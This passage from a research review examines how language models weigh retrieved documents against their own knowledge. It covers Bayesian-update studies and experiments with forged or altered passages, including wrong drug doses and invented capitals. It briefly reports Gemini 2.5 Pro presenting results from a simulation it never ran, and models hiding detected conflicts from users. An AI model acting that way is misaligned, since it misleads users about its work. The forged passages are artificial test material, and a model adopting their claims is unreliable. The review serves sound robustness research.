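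Actual shifts can correlate highly with expected shifts and still be consistently too small. The slope of actual against expected shifts would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, but it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models tabulated. At a slope of 0.48, a report with a ratio of 68 would multiply the odds by only about 7.6. The odds of Spain against Argentina would rise from 0.125 to 0.95, and the model would still narrowly favour Argentina.

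Imran and colleagues do not settle what flattens the slope, though they found flatter slopes where the evidence was less probable text. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, even for a model that updated correctly on average. The shifts went in the expected direction in only 64% to 76% of comparisons, and random error is less likely to explain that result.

Where a service hides token probabilities, the experimenter can ask for the numbers outright. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how likely an outcome X is, how likely it is given some evidence E, how likely E is if X is true, and how likely E is if X is false. From the prior and the two likelihoods they compute the posterior that the model ought to have stated:

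P*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to Spain being champions. It also assigns a 90% probability to seeing a report that they are champions if this is true, and 2% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.018), or 83%. If the model states 60% after reading the report, it has moved too little given its own estimates.

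Atwell and colleagues used questions without certain answers, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. When they asked for each probability with a single direct question, the typical gap between stated and computed posteriors (the root mean square error) was 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.269 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.307 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.454 for a Mistral model with 7 billion. Model size therefore mattered much less than in the coherence study. But the two studies used different measures, and a model can rank its updates well, which produces a high correlation, while getting their sizes wrong. Imran and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier study that found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

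The gap can also shrink by accident. Atwell and colleagues added the user's opinion to some prompts to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In cases where GPT-4o-mini had moved too little, the opinion reduced its error by 0.104, because it pushed the model in the direction it should already have moved. The opinion increased the error by 0.097 in cases where the model had moved too far.

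Both studies test a model against likelihoods the model itself supplied, so it can pass while being badly wrong about the world. If it assigns a report of a Spanish win the same probability whether or not Spain won, its likelihood ratio is 1, and ignoring the report and still answering "Argentina" is consistent with Bayes' rule. A gullible model that assigns almost no probability to false reports can also pass.

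### Evidence of known strength

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides an outside standard by using an invented world in which the correct posterior can be calculated. The proteins in it have made-up names, and the prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the distribution of every measurement. The model receives measurements one at a time and, after each one, states the probability of each protein.

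Without step-by-step reasoning, all five open models tested did badly. In one example with four equally likely proteins, a single measurement should have left one protein at 96.7%, another at 3.3%, and the other two at zero. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It favored the right protein, but its answer implied a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 29. Over a series of measurements, such errors made the models' final success rates at least 30% lower than that of a Bayesian program that also chose its own experiments.

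With reasoning enabled, Gemma got the example exactly right, and the newer models' errors on the simpler version of the task nearly disappeared. In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this but couldn't run code, and it reported results from a simulation it hadn't run. It assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When given a Python environment, it wrote and ran a sound simulation, and its answers for every protein were within two percentage points of the correct probabilities.

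These models can evidently calculate how far to update when given the likelihoods. A search result comes without them, so the model has to estimate from a web address and a few paragraphs how often such a page would be wrong.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, come closer to that problem by telling the model how accurate a source is. For multiple-choice questions with four options, they described a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options. If a model accepts this description, the predictor's choice carries a likelihood ratio of 3r / (1 − r). At 95% accuracy the ratio is 57. At 25%, which is no better than guessing, it is 1, and at 5% it is about 0.16, so the choice is evidence against the option chosen.

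They asked each question 200 times or more with and without the hint and counted the answers. Under Bayes' rule, raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by 361. It multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen 3.5 2B and about 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggestion on average even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25% or zero. The models could use explicit negative evidence, since both moved away from an answer when a professor told them it was wrong, but they failed to infer the same thing from a low accuracy figure.

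A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 1.6. Guo and colleagues also put hints inside a mock retrieved passage, and an explicit warning not to trust the passage weakened the hints' effect but left it well above zero. Both models have only around 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better to cues about whether to trust a source.

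### How much of the prior survives

A model can judge a snippet correctly and still reach the wrong belief if it disregards its prior. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025) describes a system that searches for scientific findings by looking for results that change a model's beliefs. In a note added in February 2026, the researchers report a test of whether GPT-4o could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. Its prior belief in the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" was 0.96, which fell to 0.51 after they added 25 supporting and 25 contradictory facts to the prompt. Their system's explicit update gave 0.74, and they concluded that the model had ignored its prior.

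The explicit update is a doubtful standard, though. The system collects true-or-false replies before and after showing the evidence and pools the two sets as if they were equally informative, which gives a result close to the average of 0.96 and 0.51. If the supporting and opposing facts cancelled out, their likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds should have stayed at 24 to 1, which is a belief of 0.96.

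A large drop could also be justified. If health strongly predicts lifespan, a fair sample of research shouldn't split evenly, so a model that treated the 50 facts as such a sample would have good reason to lower its belief. One hypothesis tested on one model isn't enough to settle which reading is right, but the drop to 0.51 shows that text in the prompt can displace a firm prior.

Kawada and Kellis measured this displacement on a larger scale. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer, which came either from a user or from a tool such as a calculator. They then fitted

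log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + effect of the evidence

A Bayesian gives the prior full weight, so w is 1. In nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. In every model, w was lower when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Search results often reach a model as tool output, so the lower range may be the better guide to retrieval, although the tools here returned numbers rather than web pages.

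If w is 0.4, the prior odds of 0.125 become about 0.44 before the snippet has any effect, so the snippet needs to contribute a factor of only about 20, rather than 68. To tell whether a model gives its prior too little weight or the source too much, we need many questions with different prior odds.

Guo and colleagues used such questions, and their results suggest the opposite. For suggestions from a professor, a friend or a dog, the average shift was nearly the same whether the suggested answer had started at 10% or 90%. In the formula, w was between 0.9 and 1.1. Guo and colleagues let their models reason before answering and counted the final answers, while Kawada and Kellis read the probability of each answer directly and compared different proposed answers to the same problem. Either difference might explain the disagreement, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and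 questions.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

When a model says Spain has a 60% chance, it may not act accordingly. Atwell and colleagues avoid the question of inner beliefs by treating stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments", which are worth checking because users may rely on them. But these probabilities change with the form of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rose from 0.269 to 0.498 when the researchers asked how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true.

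Jhang found the same sensitivity in newer systems. The study gave 15 set-ups, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, sentences that make an everyday conclusion more or less likely. On average, the estimates from every set-up moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. But asking for five weighted estimates instead of one changed the measured movement by between -13.7 and +0.5 points, so a model could appear to update too little because of how it was asked. There is no agreed correct size for the sentences' effect, and Jhang does not say how far the estimates should have moved.

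*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their decisions. On its heart dataset, both GPT and Llama models stated different beliefs depending on how the task was framed.

Paired probes have an added difficulty because they ask the grounded and ungrounded questions in separate conversations, where stated probabilities are less consistent. Filbry and colleagues looked for sets of stated probabilities that break the basic rules, such as 60% for one outcome and 50% for its opposite. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, nearly every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A paired probe can't use a single chat, because the model would see its earlier answer. Guo and colleagues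 avoided stated probabilities by counting sampled answers, which measures how often the model gives each answer.

Another check doesn't need the disputed likelihoods. Before reading a snippet, a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction, so its prior must equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how probable it considers each snippet. In the running example, the two clear snippets leave Spain at 85% and 3%. If those were the only possible snippets, a prior of 10% would be coherent only if the model expected to see the report of Spain's win about 9% of the time. If it thought the two snippets equally likely, its prior should have been 44%.

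*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* includes a test based on this principle. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier work in which modern language models violated a closely related condition, the martingale property, in controlled experiments with synthetic data. A violation means that the prior and the updates are inconsistent with each other, but either one could be wrong.

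## Experiments that alter the retrieved document

A researcher can avoid estimating likelihoods by putting a known error into a document and checking whether the model repeats it. Many of the published figures on deference come from such experiments. In some, models keep giving the answers they learned in training, and in others they repeat almost anything the document says. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the error.

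### Swapped names and fluent forgeries

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues made their name swaps with a program that drew each substitute at random from the dataset's other answers of the same type (person, place, organisation, date or number). In one passage, the program replaced Saint Peter, as guard of the gates of heaven, with the British fashion designer Mary Quant.

The experiments mainly used T5, a text-generating model, after training it to answer questions from a passage. When trained on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. When trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it gave the original answer in up to 75%. The memorization ratio, which is the share of original answers among all original and substituted answers, rose with model size. On questions like those in the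 training data, it went from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion.

T5 relied on memory partly because of how it was trained. A search program supplied the training passages, and many of them didn't contain the answer. The ratio was higher when the search results in training were worse. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data lowered the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

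The substitutions could also be easy to notice. In a sample the researchers read, 84% of the substituted answers were grammatical in context, compared with 98% of the originals, but a grammatical sentence can still make no sense. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested the same eight models on passages with swapped names and on more convincing forgeries. One swapped passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which most of the sentence supports. For the more convincing forgeries, they asked ChatGPT to write a passage from scratch in support of a wrong answer. In one, ChatGPT wrote that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom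 of France, cited the French government's website and described a royal palace in the town.

To establish what each model believed, the researchers first had it answer without evidence and write a background passage supporting its answer. They dropped questions where the model changed its answer when shown that passage, or where a separate program judged that a passage didn't support its answer. They then showed the model the forged evidence and had it choose between its own answer, the one in the forged evidence and "uncertain".

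The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, often kept their answers when names were swapped in the passage, but almost always changed them when given fluent forgeries. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the memorization ratio with two forged passages and none supporting the model's original answer was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. The five open models were all below 5%. Results varied more on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, with ratios from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

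The same models received both kinds of forgery, so the gap can't be due only to the change from T5 to chat models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the gap to the coherence of the passages. But the fluent passages also contained more evidence. The Néma passage gives reasons to believe its claim, while the London sentence gives none and even contains a clue against its own claim. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fluent prose from the effect of additional supporting claims, and a careful reader might reasonably respond to both.

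The models kept their own answers much more often when a passage supporting those answers appeared beside the forged one. GPT-4's memorization ratio rose to 65.4% with one passage on each side, and was still 50.3% with two forged passages and one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term may be unfair when there is one passage on each side, because two equally reliable passages cancel out and a model with a firm prior should then keep its answer.

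The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% of the time when the forged passage came first, so it evidently favoured whichever passage came last.

### ClashEval and errors of graded size

*ClashEval* tests how large an error a model will accept, which a test with one forged answer per question can't show. Wu and colleagues made several versions of each document, with errors from slight to absurd. They report 1,294 questions in six domains, but their domain totals add up to 1,278: 249 on drug doses, 238 on news, 191 on Olympic records, and 200 each on years, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, mostly from Wikipedia, the Associated Press and the medical reference site UpToDate.

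They multiplied doses, sporting times and figures in the news by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They altered each name and place in three ways. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the comical "Blob Lawnface".

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation or aggression associated with psychiatric disorders in adults. According to the reference page, it is 30 mg. GPT-4o gave these answers:

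| Dose stated in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The correct document fixed the model's mistake, and the document with a tenfold overdose had no effect. But the model also accepted 45 mg, one and a half times the true maximum. Distance from the model's own answer of 20 mg doesn't explain this, because the model didn't accept 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is. Some of the pattern could also be chance, since only one answer is shown per document.

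Most of the olanzapine runs don't count towards the main results, which cover cases where exactly one source was right. GPT-4o's ungrounded answer of 20 mg was wrong, so only the run with the unaltered document qualifies. Over all such cases, the six models, in their 2024 versions, scored as follows:

| Model | Only its own answer right: followed the document | Only its own answer right: kept its answer | Only the document right: followed the document | Only the document right: kept its answer | Published "context bias" |
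|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 31.3% |

The last column is easy to misread because the published context bias figures are half the rates at which the models followed wrong documents. Wu and colleagues define context bias as the chance that a model answers wrongly when its own answer was right and the document was wrong, but the denominator apparently also includes, with equal weight, the cases where only the document was right. As a result, 31.3% is both the rate at which Claude Opus followed wrong documents and GPT-3.5's context bias, although GPT-3.5 followed wrong documents twice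 as often as Claude Opus. The published "prior bias" figures, for keeping a wrong answer against a correct document, are halved in the same way.

The published accuracy averages a model's accuracy across the two kinds of case. A model that always copied the document would score 50%, and so would one that always ignored it. Llama-3 scored 50.0%, GPT-3.5 53.9%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents about equally often, so the gap between their scores comes from the cases where the document was wrong. All of these models are now several generations old.

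The models followed the document less often when its error was larger. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship for each model, and the lines for the best models overall were steeper and started lower. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o did.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it. This held in every domain for the three models whose token probabilities were available, with confidence measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens in the run without a document. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence goes with a fall of 4.5 points in the rate of following the document. Bayes' rule requires a slope in this direction, but the result doesn't show that the models gave their priors the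 right weight, because nobody calculated what the slope should have been.

Adding four documents on similar subjects made the models follow the main document less often, whether it was right or wrong. With five documents in the prompt instead of one, GPT-4o's rate of following a wrong document fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its rate for correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's rate fell less for wrong documents, from 28.7% to 23.7%, than for correct ones, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

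Some of the alterations didn't work as intended. Asked without a document where a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered "Kharkiv". When given a page that had his birthplace changed to the comical "Simpsonsopolis", it gave the correct answer, "Simferopol", apparently because the made-up name resembled the real one.

Another item gives the Olympic record for men's 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45. The altered versions treat this as 49 seconds, which would mean skating at more than 700 km/h. The "tenfold error" of 8 minutes 10 seconds is more believable than the supposedly correct time, and GPT-4o followed it. A few such items wouldn't change the ranking of the models, but they make the relationship between the size of an error and its effect less clear.

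### Choosing between the two answers by probability

If confident answers are more often right, a program could use the probabilities to choose between the answers given with and without the retrieved document. Wu and colleagues tried this by keeping the answer with the higher average token probability, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%.

Because the probabilities of grounded and ungrounded answers were distributed very differently, comparing them directly was lopsided, and an improved version compared percentiles instead. For example, if "Argentina" has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70% of ungrounded answers, and "Spain" has 0.90, higher than only 30% of grounded ones, the percentile comparison selects "Argentina" even though "Spain" has the higher raw probability. With percentiles, GPT-4o reached 75.4%, GPT-3.5 70.1% and Llama-3 64.9%. Reverting to the ungrounded answer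 at random, often enough to match the prior bias, gave only 57.5%, so the probabilities carried useful information.

The invented example also shows the drawback, since "Spain" is the correct answer. When the published figures are doubled to undo the halving, they show that GPT-4o followed wrong documents 21.4% of the time instead of 60.8%, but kept a wrong answer against a correct document 17% of the time instead of about 4%. For Llama-3, the latter rate reached 37.6%. Llama-3's probabilities were already a poor guide to correctness. Its ungrounded answers had a higher average probability than GPT-4o's, 0.73 against 0.68, although only 22.8% of them were right, compared with 46.7% for GPT-4o.

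Whether the correction helps overall depends on how often the documents are wrong. If the share of answers matching neither source stays about the same, the correction raises GPT-4o's accuracy by roughly 40 points where only its own answer is right and lowers it by roughly 13 where only the document is right. It therefore helps overall only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of these cases. *ClashEval* deliberately contains far more errors than ordinary search results, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a correction that raises accuracy there could lower it in a system with a good search engine.

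Later methods use training to try to avoid this trade-off. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores how closely a passage matches the question in topic, how far it agrees in fact, and whether the model could answer unaided. A small trained component passes the three scores to the model along with the question. Compared with ordinary prompting, misleading passages overrode the model 29.3 points less often, and good passages filled gaps in its knowledge 21.4 points more often. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside user can't add it to a commercial assistant.

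### Forged documents and newer models

Newer models still follow forged documents, though how often depends on the forgery. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They reused the fluent forgeries of Xie and colleagues, which are now a standard test set called ConflictQA. They also used passages from FaithEval, whose documents contradict common sense or widely accepted facts, and wrote new forgeries on health, economics and psychology.

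For the new forgeries, they took difficult multiple-choice questions and picked the most plausible wrong option for each. A language model then wrote a document supporting that option without being told whether it was correct, which should remove some of the signs of deliberate invention. They kept the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document.

The models usually adopted the document's answer on every set except FaithEval. They followed the new forgeries more often than the older ones, and the psychology documents most of all. This fits the *ClashEval* result that models are more likely to accept plausible errors than obvious ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also found that most of the five models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly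 always followed a single contradicting sentence.

Luo and colleagues also asked for a short justification with each answer, and only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. When a model mentioned the conflict, it usually kept its own answer. Gemini and the two open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the text meant for the user.

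A model can score well on altered documents without resisting the alterations. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, altered 2,250 documents by swapping names, shifting dates, inserting contradictions or adding distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of the questions correctly with no document and 63.0% with an altered one. Even documents with swapped names raised accuracy, from 43.7% to 58.4%. The altered documents must therefore have kept a good deal of useful information, and some of the correct answers probably came from them.

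Three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4% on the same documents. They may have been better at spotting errors, but Gemini wrote the alterations, and Chen and colleagues say they can't rule out that a model is more easily fooled by alterations it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test using passages that asserted popular misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and accuracy with an ordinary prompt was 15%.

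### Real documents

People usually give a model a search engine so that correct documents can fix its mistakes, but most forgery experiments test the reverse. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested the usual case with six question-answering datasets that include genuine passages. They asked each question without the passage and kept only the answers that were wrong and incompatible with it. For example, when asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the model answered "malaria", but the passage says cholera.

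With the passage in the prompt, the models rarely kept the wrong answer they had given without it. Llama2-7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, Mistral-7B in 0.1% to 3.3%, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. But Llama2-7B gave the correct answer only 77% of the time on average and switched to a different wrong answer in another 21% of cases, so misreading the passage caused far more of its errors than keeping its original answer.

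Kortukov and colleagues contrast these figures with the 20% and 75% that Longpre and colleagues found. Besides using real passages, Kortukov and colleagues tested newer models and studied wrong beliefs, whereas the 2021 experiment studied right ones. If models hold wrong beliefs less firmly, a document will override them more easily, however it was written. The *ClashEval* figures suggest that this matters. Its models also rarely kept a wrong answer against a correct document (4% to 7% of the time), but they kept a right answer against a wrong document 21% to 59% of the time.

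In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, the passage often mentioned that answer. For example, when asked who the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show was, a model kept its answer of "Beyoncé" even though the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the passages that failed to correct it, compared with 5% to 28% of all passages.

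Two interventions tested whether a model keeps its wrong answer because the passage mentions it. Masking the wrong answer in the passage made Llama2-7B less likely to keep it, by up to 1.6 percentage points. But the share of correct answers didn't rise, so the replies that changed mostly became other wrong answers. Adding the wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On Natural Questions, it raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5%.

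The World Cup example has the same weakness, because a report that Spain beat Argentina has to mention Argentina. If a model already believes Argentina are champions, the snippet that should correct it also contains its existing answer.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved corrections is not a significant problem in practice, but every question in their test came with one relevant passage containing the right answer, which real searches don't always return. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) searched Google and Bing for evidence on 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Paid annotators judged whether each of 5,490 snippets supported or refuted its claim. Half of the snippets took no clear position or didn't contain enough information to decide, and the forged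 datasets include no such snippets.

Conflicts were also less common than in the forged sets. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 58% of the real snippets that supported a claim, compared with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a set built from sentence templates, and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA. A rate of 58% isn't rare, although Augenstein, a co-author of the study, calls knowledge conflicts rare in retrieved data. The rate over all retrieved snippets must be lower, since half of them take no clear position. Models probably also often misjudge the kind of claims that need fact-checking, which would raise the rate.

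To measure how much a snippet affected the model, Hagström and colleagues asked for a verdict of true, false or none, with and without the snippet. For each verdict they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

(P_with − P_without) / (1 − P_without) if the probability rose
(P_with − P_without) / P_without if it fell

Their ACU (accumulated context usage) score averages the three results, counting each as positive if the probability moved in the direction the snippet supports and negative otherwise. For example, if a match report on the claim that Spain are world champions moves the probability of "true" from 0.10 to 0.85, "false" from 0.80 to 0.10 and "none" from 0.10 to 0.05, the three results are 0.83, 0.88 and 0.50, and the score is 0.74. A score of 1 means the model followed the snippet completely, and a negative score means its verdict moved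 the opposite way.

On the forged sets, the two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, used supporting passages much more than refuting ones, and refuting passages often had negative scores. With real snippets, supporting passages had less effect and negative scores were rare. The forged data therefore exaggerated both how much supporting passages influenced the models and how often refuting passages pushed them away from what the passage said.

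No single feature of a real snippet, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, predicted its effect well. Refuting snippets from fact-checking sites had more influence, perhaps because they address the claim directly and assertively. Both models were small, and judging a claim differs from answering a question, so the scores may not carry over to current assistants.

The choice of facts can also make results from forged passages misleading. Augenstein describes experiments with DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts that never change from facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. Altered passages shifted the models' answers more on fixed facts than on changing ones, although changing facts are the ones a search most often needs to update. An experiment that alters the capital of France in a passage may therefore overstate how easily a retrieved snippet would update a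 model's answer about who the world champions are.

The scoring may account for some of that difference, since the experiments used a variant of the persuasion score. In the earlier example, where "Spain" rose from 10% to 85%, the original version of the score was 1.58 nats. If a false answer to a fixed question rises from 0.1% to 85% while the true answer falls from 98% to 10%, that score is about 5.6 nats, even though the model would give the snippet's answer equally often in both cases.

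## How wording, prior commitment and unrelated text change the result

The experiments so far mostly changed only the document. Changing the rest of the prompt while keeping the same document can shift the share of answers that follow it as much as switching models does, and sometimes far more.

### One false sentence, several prompts

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 PopQA questions, many about films and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence stating a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film.

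The models first answered with no document, and then with the false sentence directly before the question. A third prompt added the model's first answer ahead of the false sentence, with wording such as "You said 'Christopher Nolan'. Now:". The fourth was a two-turn conversation in which the first answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then presented the false sentence and repeated the question. These tests and a smaller test of instructions took 9,970 calls to the models.

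| Model | Right with no document | Followed the false sentence, shown alone | Followed it after "You said" | Followed it after its own earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

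Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about 14 points less often when their own earlier reply was in the conversation. A written reminder of that reply, worded as "You said", had much less effect. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat the reminder as the user's claim rather than their own commitment. For Llama, the reminder had as much effect as the real earlier turn, and for Gemini, neither had much effect.

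The share of DeepSeek's replies that followed the false sentence fell to 53.4%, but another 25.5% matched neither that sentence nor its first answer. Among the rest, about 72% followed the false sentence, which is close to Llama's rate. The fall to 53.4% therefore overstates how often DeepSeek kept its first answer.

The study explains such differences by distinguishing three regimes. In the first, the model sees only a document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also a factor, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the task specifies which source to use. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to contradict one another partly because they compared results from different regimes.

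To test the third regime, each model answered 100 of the questions under two instructions. Told to use only the document, every model followed the false sentence in 100% of the replies that matched either source. Told to use their own knowledge, the models followed it in 6.1% to 70.8% of such replies. These percentages also leave out replies that match neither source, and a breakdown by popularity in the paper makes it possible to work out how many there were:

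| Model, told to use its own knowledge | Published rate of following the sentence | Followed it | Kept the trained answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The main result holds, since Claude went from following the sentence nearly always to following it five times in 100. But Gemini's 11.8% is based on only 51 replies. Jeripity Venkata takes it as proof that Gemini can resist a document when told to. The figure supports that to a point, but in almost half of the cases Gemini gave neither answer. It may often have had no correct answer to give, as it got only 46.2% of the full set right with no document. The scoring program also ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could have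 missed a reply of just "Nolan".

The instruction to use their own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so some of the effect may come from the warning rather than the task. Sun and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 suggests that an instruction to rely on memory doesn't always work this well.

### Commitment, or a hint that the sources disagree

The two-turn conversation's result is hard to interpret because the user says "New source disagrees" before the false sentence, and none of the other prompts contthose words. Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% could come from its earlier reply, from being told that a source disagrees, or from the user asking the same question twice.

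The announcement might make the model more cautious, in which case commitment explains less than the full 14 points, or it might signal that the user wants a new answer, in which case commitment explains more. Luo and colleagues found that models which mentioned a conflict usually kept their own answer, which slightly favours the first possibility. Two further runs would show which is right, one with the conversation but without those three words, and one with the words but no earlier reply.

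Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of commitment by hiding a model's earlier answer from it. Each model first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then reported the answer and accuracy of another model, which was invented. Half of the time this prompt also showed the model its own first answer, and otherwise it had "xx" in its place. The advice was the same in both cases.

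When the advice contradicted its first answer, Google's Gemma 3 12B switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. The researchers also tested an easy question about which of two numbers was even. The model changed its answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the right answer was shown, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown.

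Gemma switched answers less often when it could see its earlier answer, but only when the prompt presented that answer as its own. Averaged over all kinds of advice, including advice that agreed with the model, Gemma switched 32.5% of the time with its answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible. When the prompt credited the answer to a different model, Gemma switched 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible.

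These experiments used two-option questions and gave the model advice instead of documents, so the size of the effect may be different for retrieval. But the results make it likely that commitment accounts for at least part of the drop in the two-turn conversation. They also suggest that running a paired probe in a single chat would understate how much a model normally defers to retrieved text.

Between two options, a source that is right 50% of the time provides no information, so a Bayesian would ignore it. Kumaran and colleagues also found that when Gemma's initial answer was hidden from it and such a source disagreed with that answer, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Some of what looks like deference to evidence is apparently a response to being contradicted, even when the source provides no information.

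### Popular facts and facts that change

In the two-turn conversation, GPT-5.5, Claude and Llama followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into thirds by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6% of the time for the least-viewed third and 71.0% for the most-viewed third. Claude's rates were 95.3% and 71.7%, and Llama's were 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini's rates hardly differed, at 96.0% and 94.5%.

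In a regression on the logarithm of page views, the odds that a model followed the sentence fell by 31% to 40% for each one-unit increase, depending on the model. If the logarithm is natural, one unit means about 2.7 times as many views. All five slopes were statistically significant, but Gemini's was no longer significant when replies matching neither source were counted as a separate outcome.

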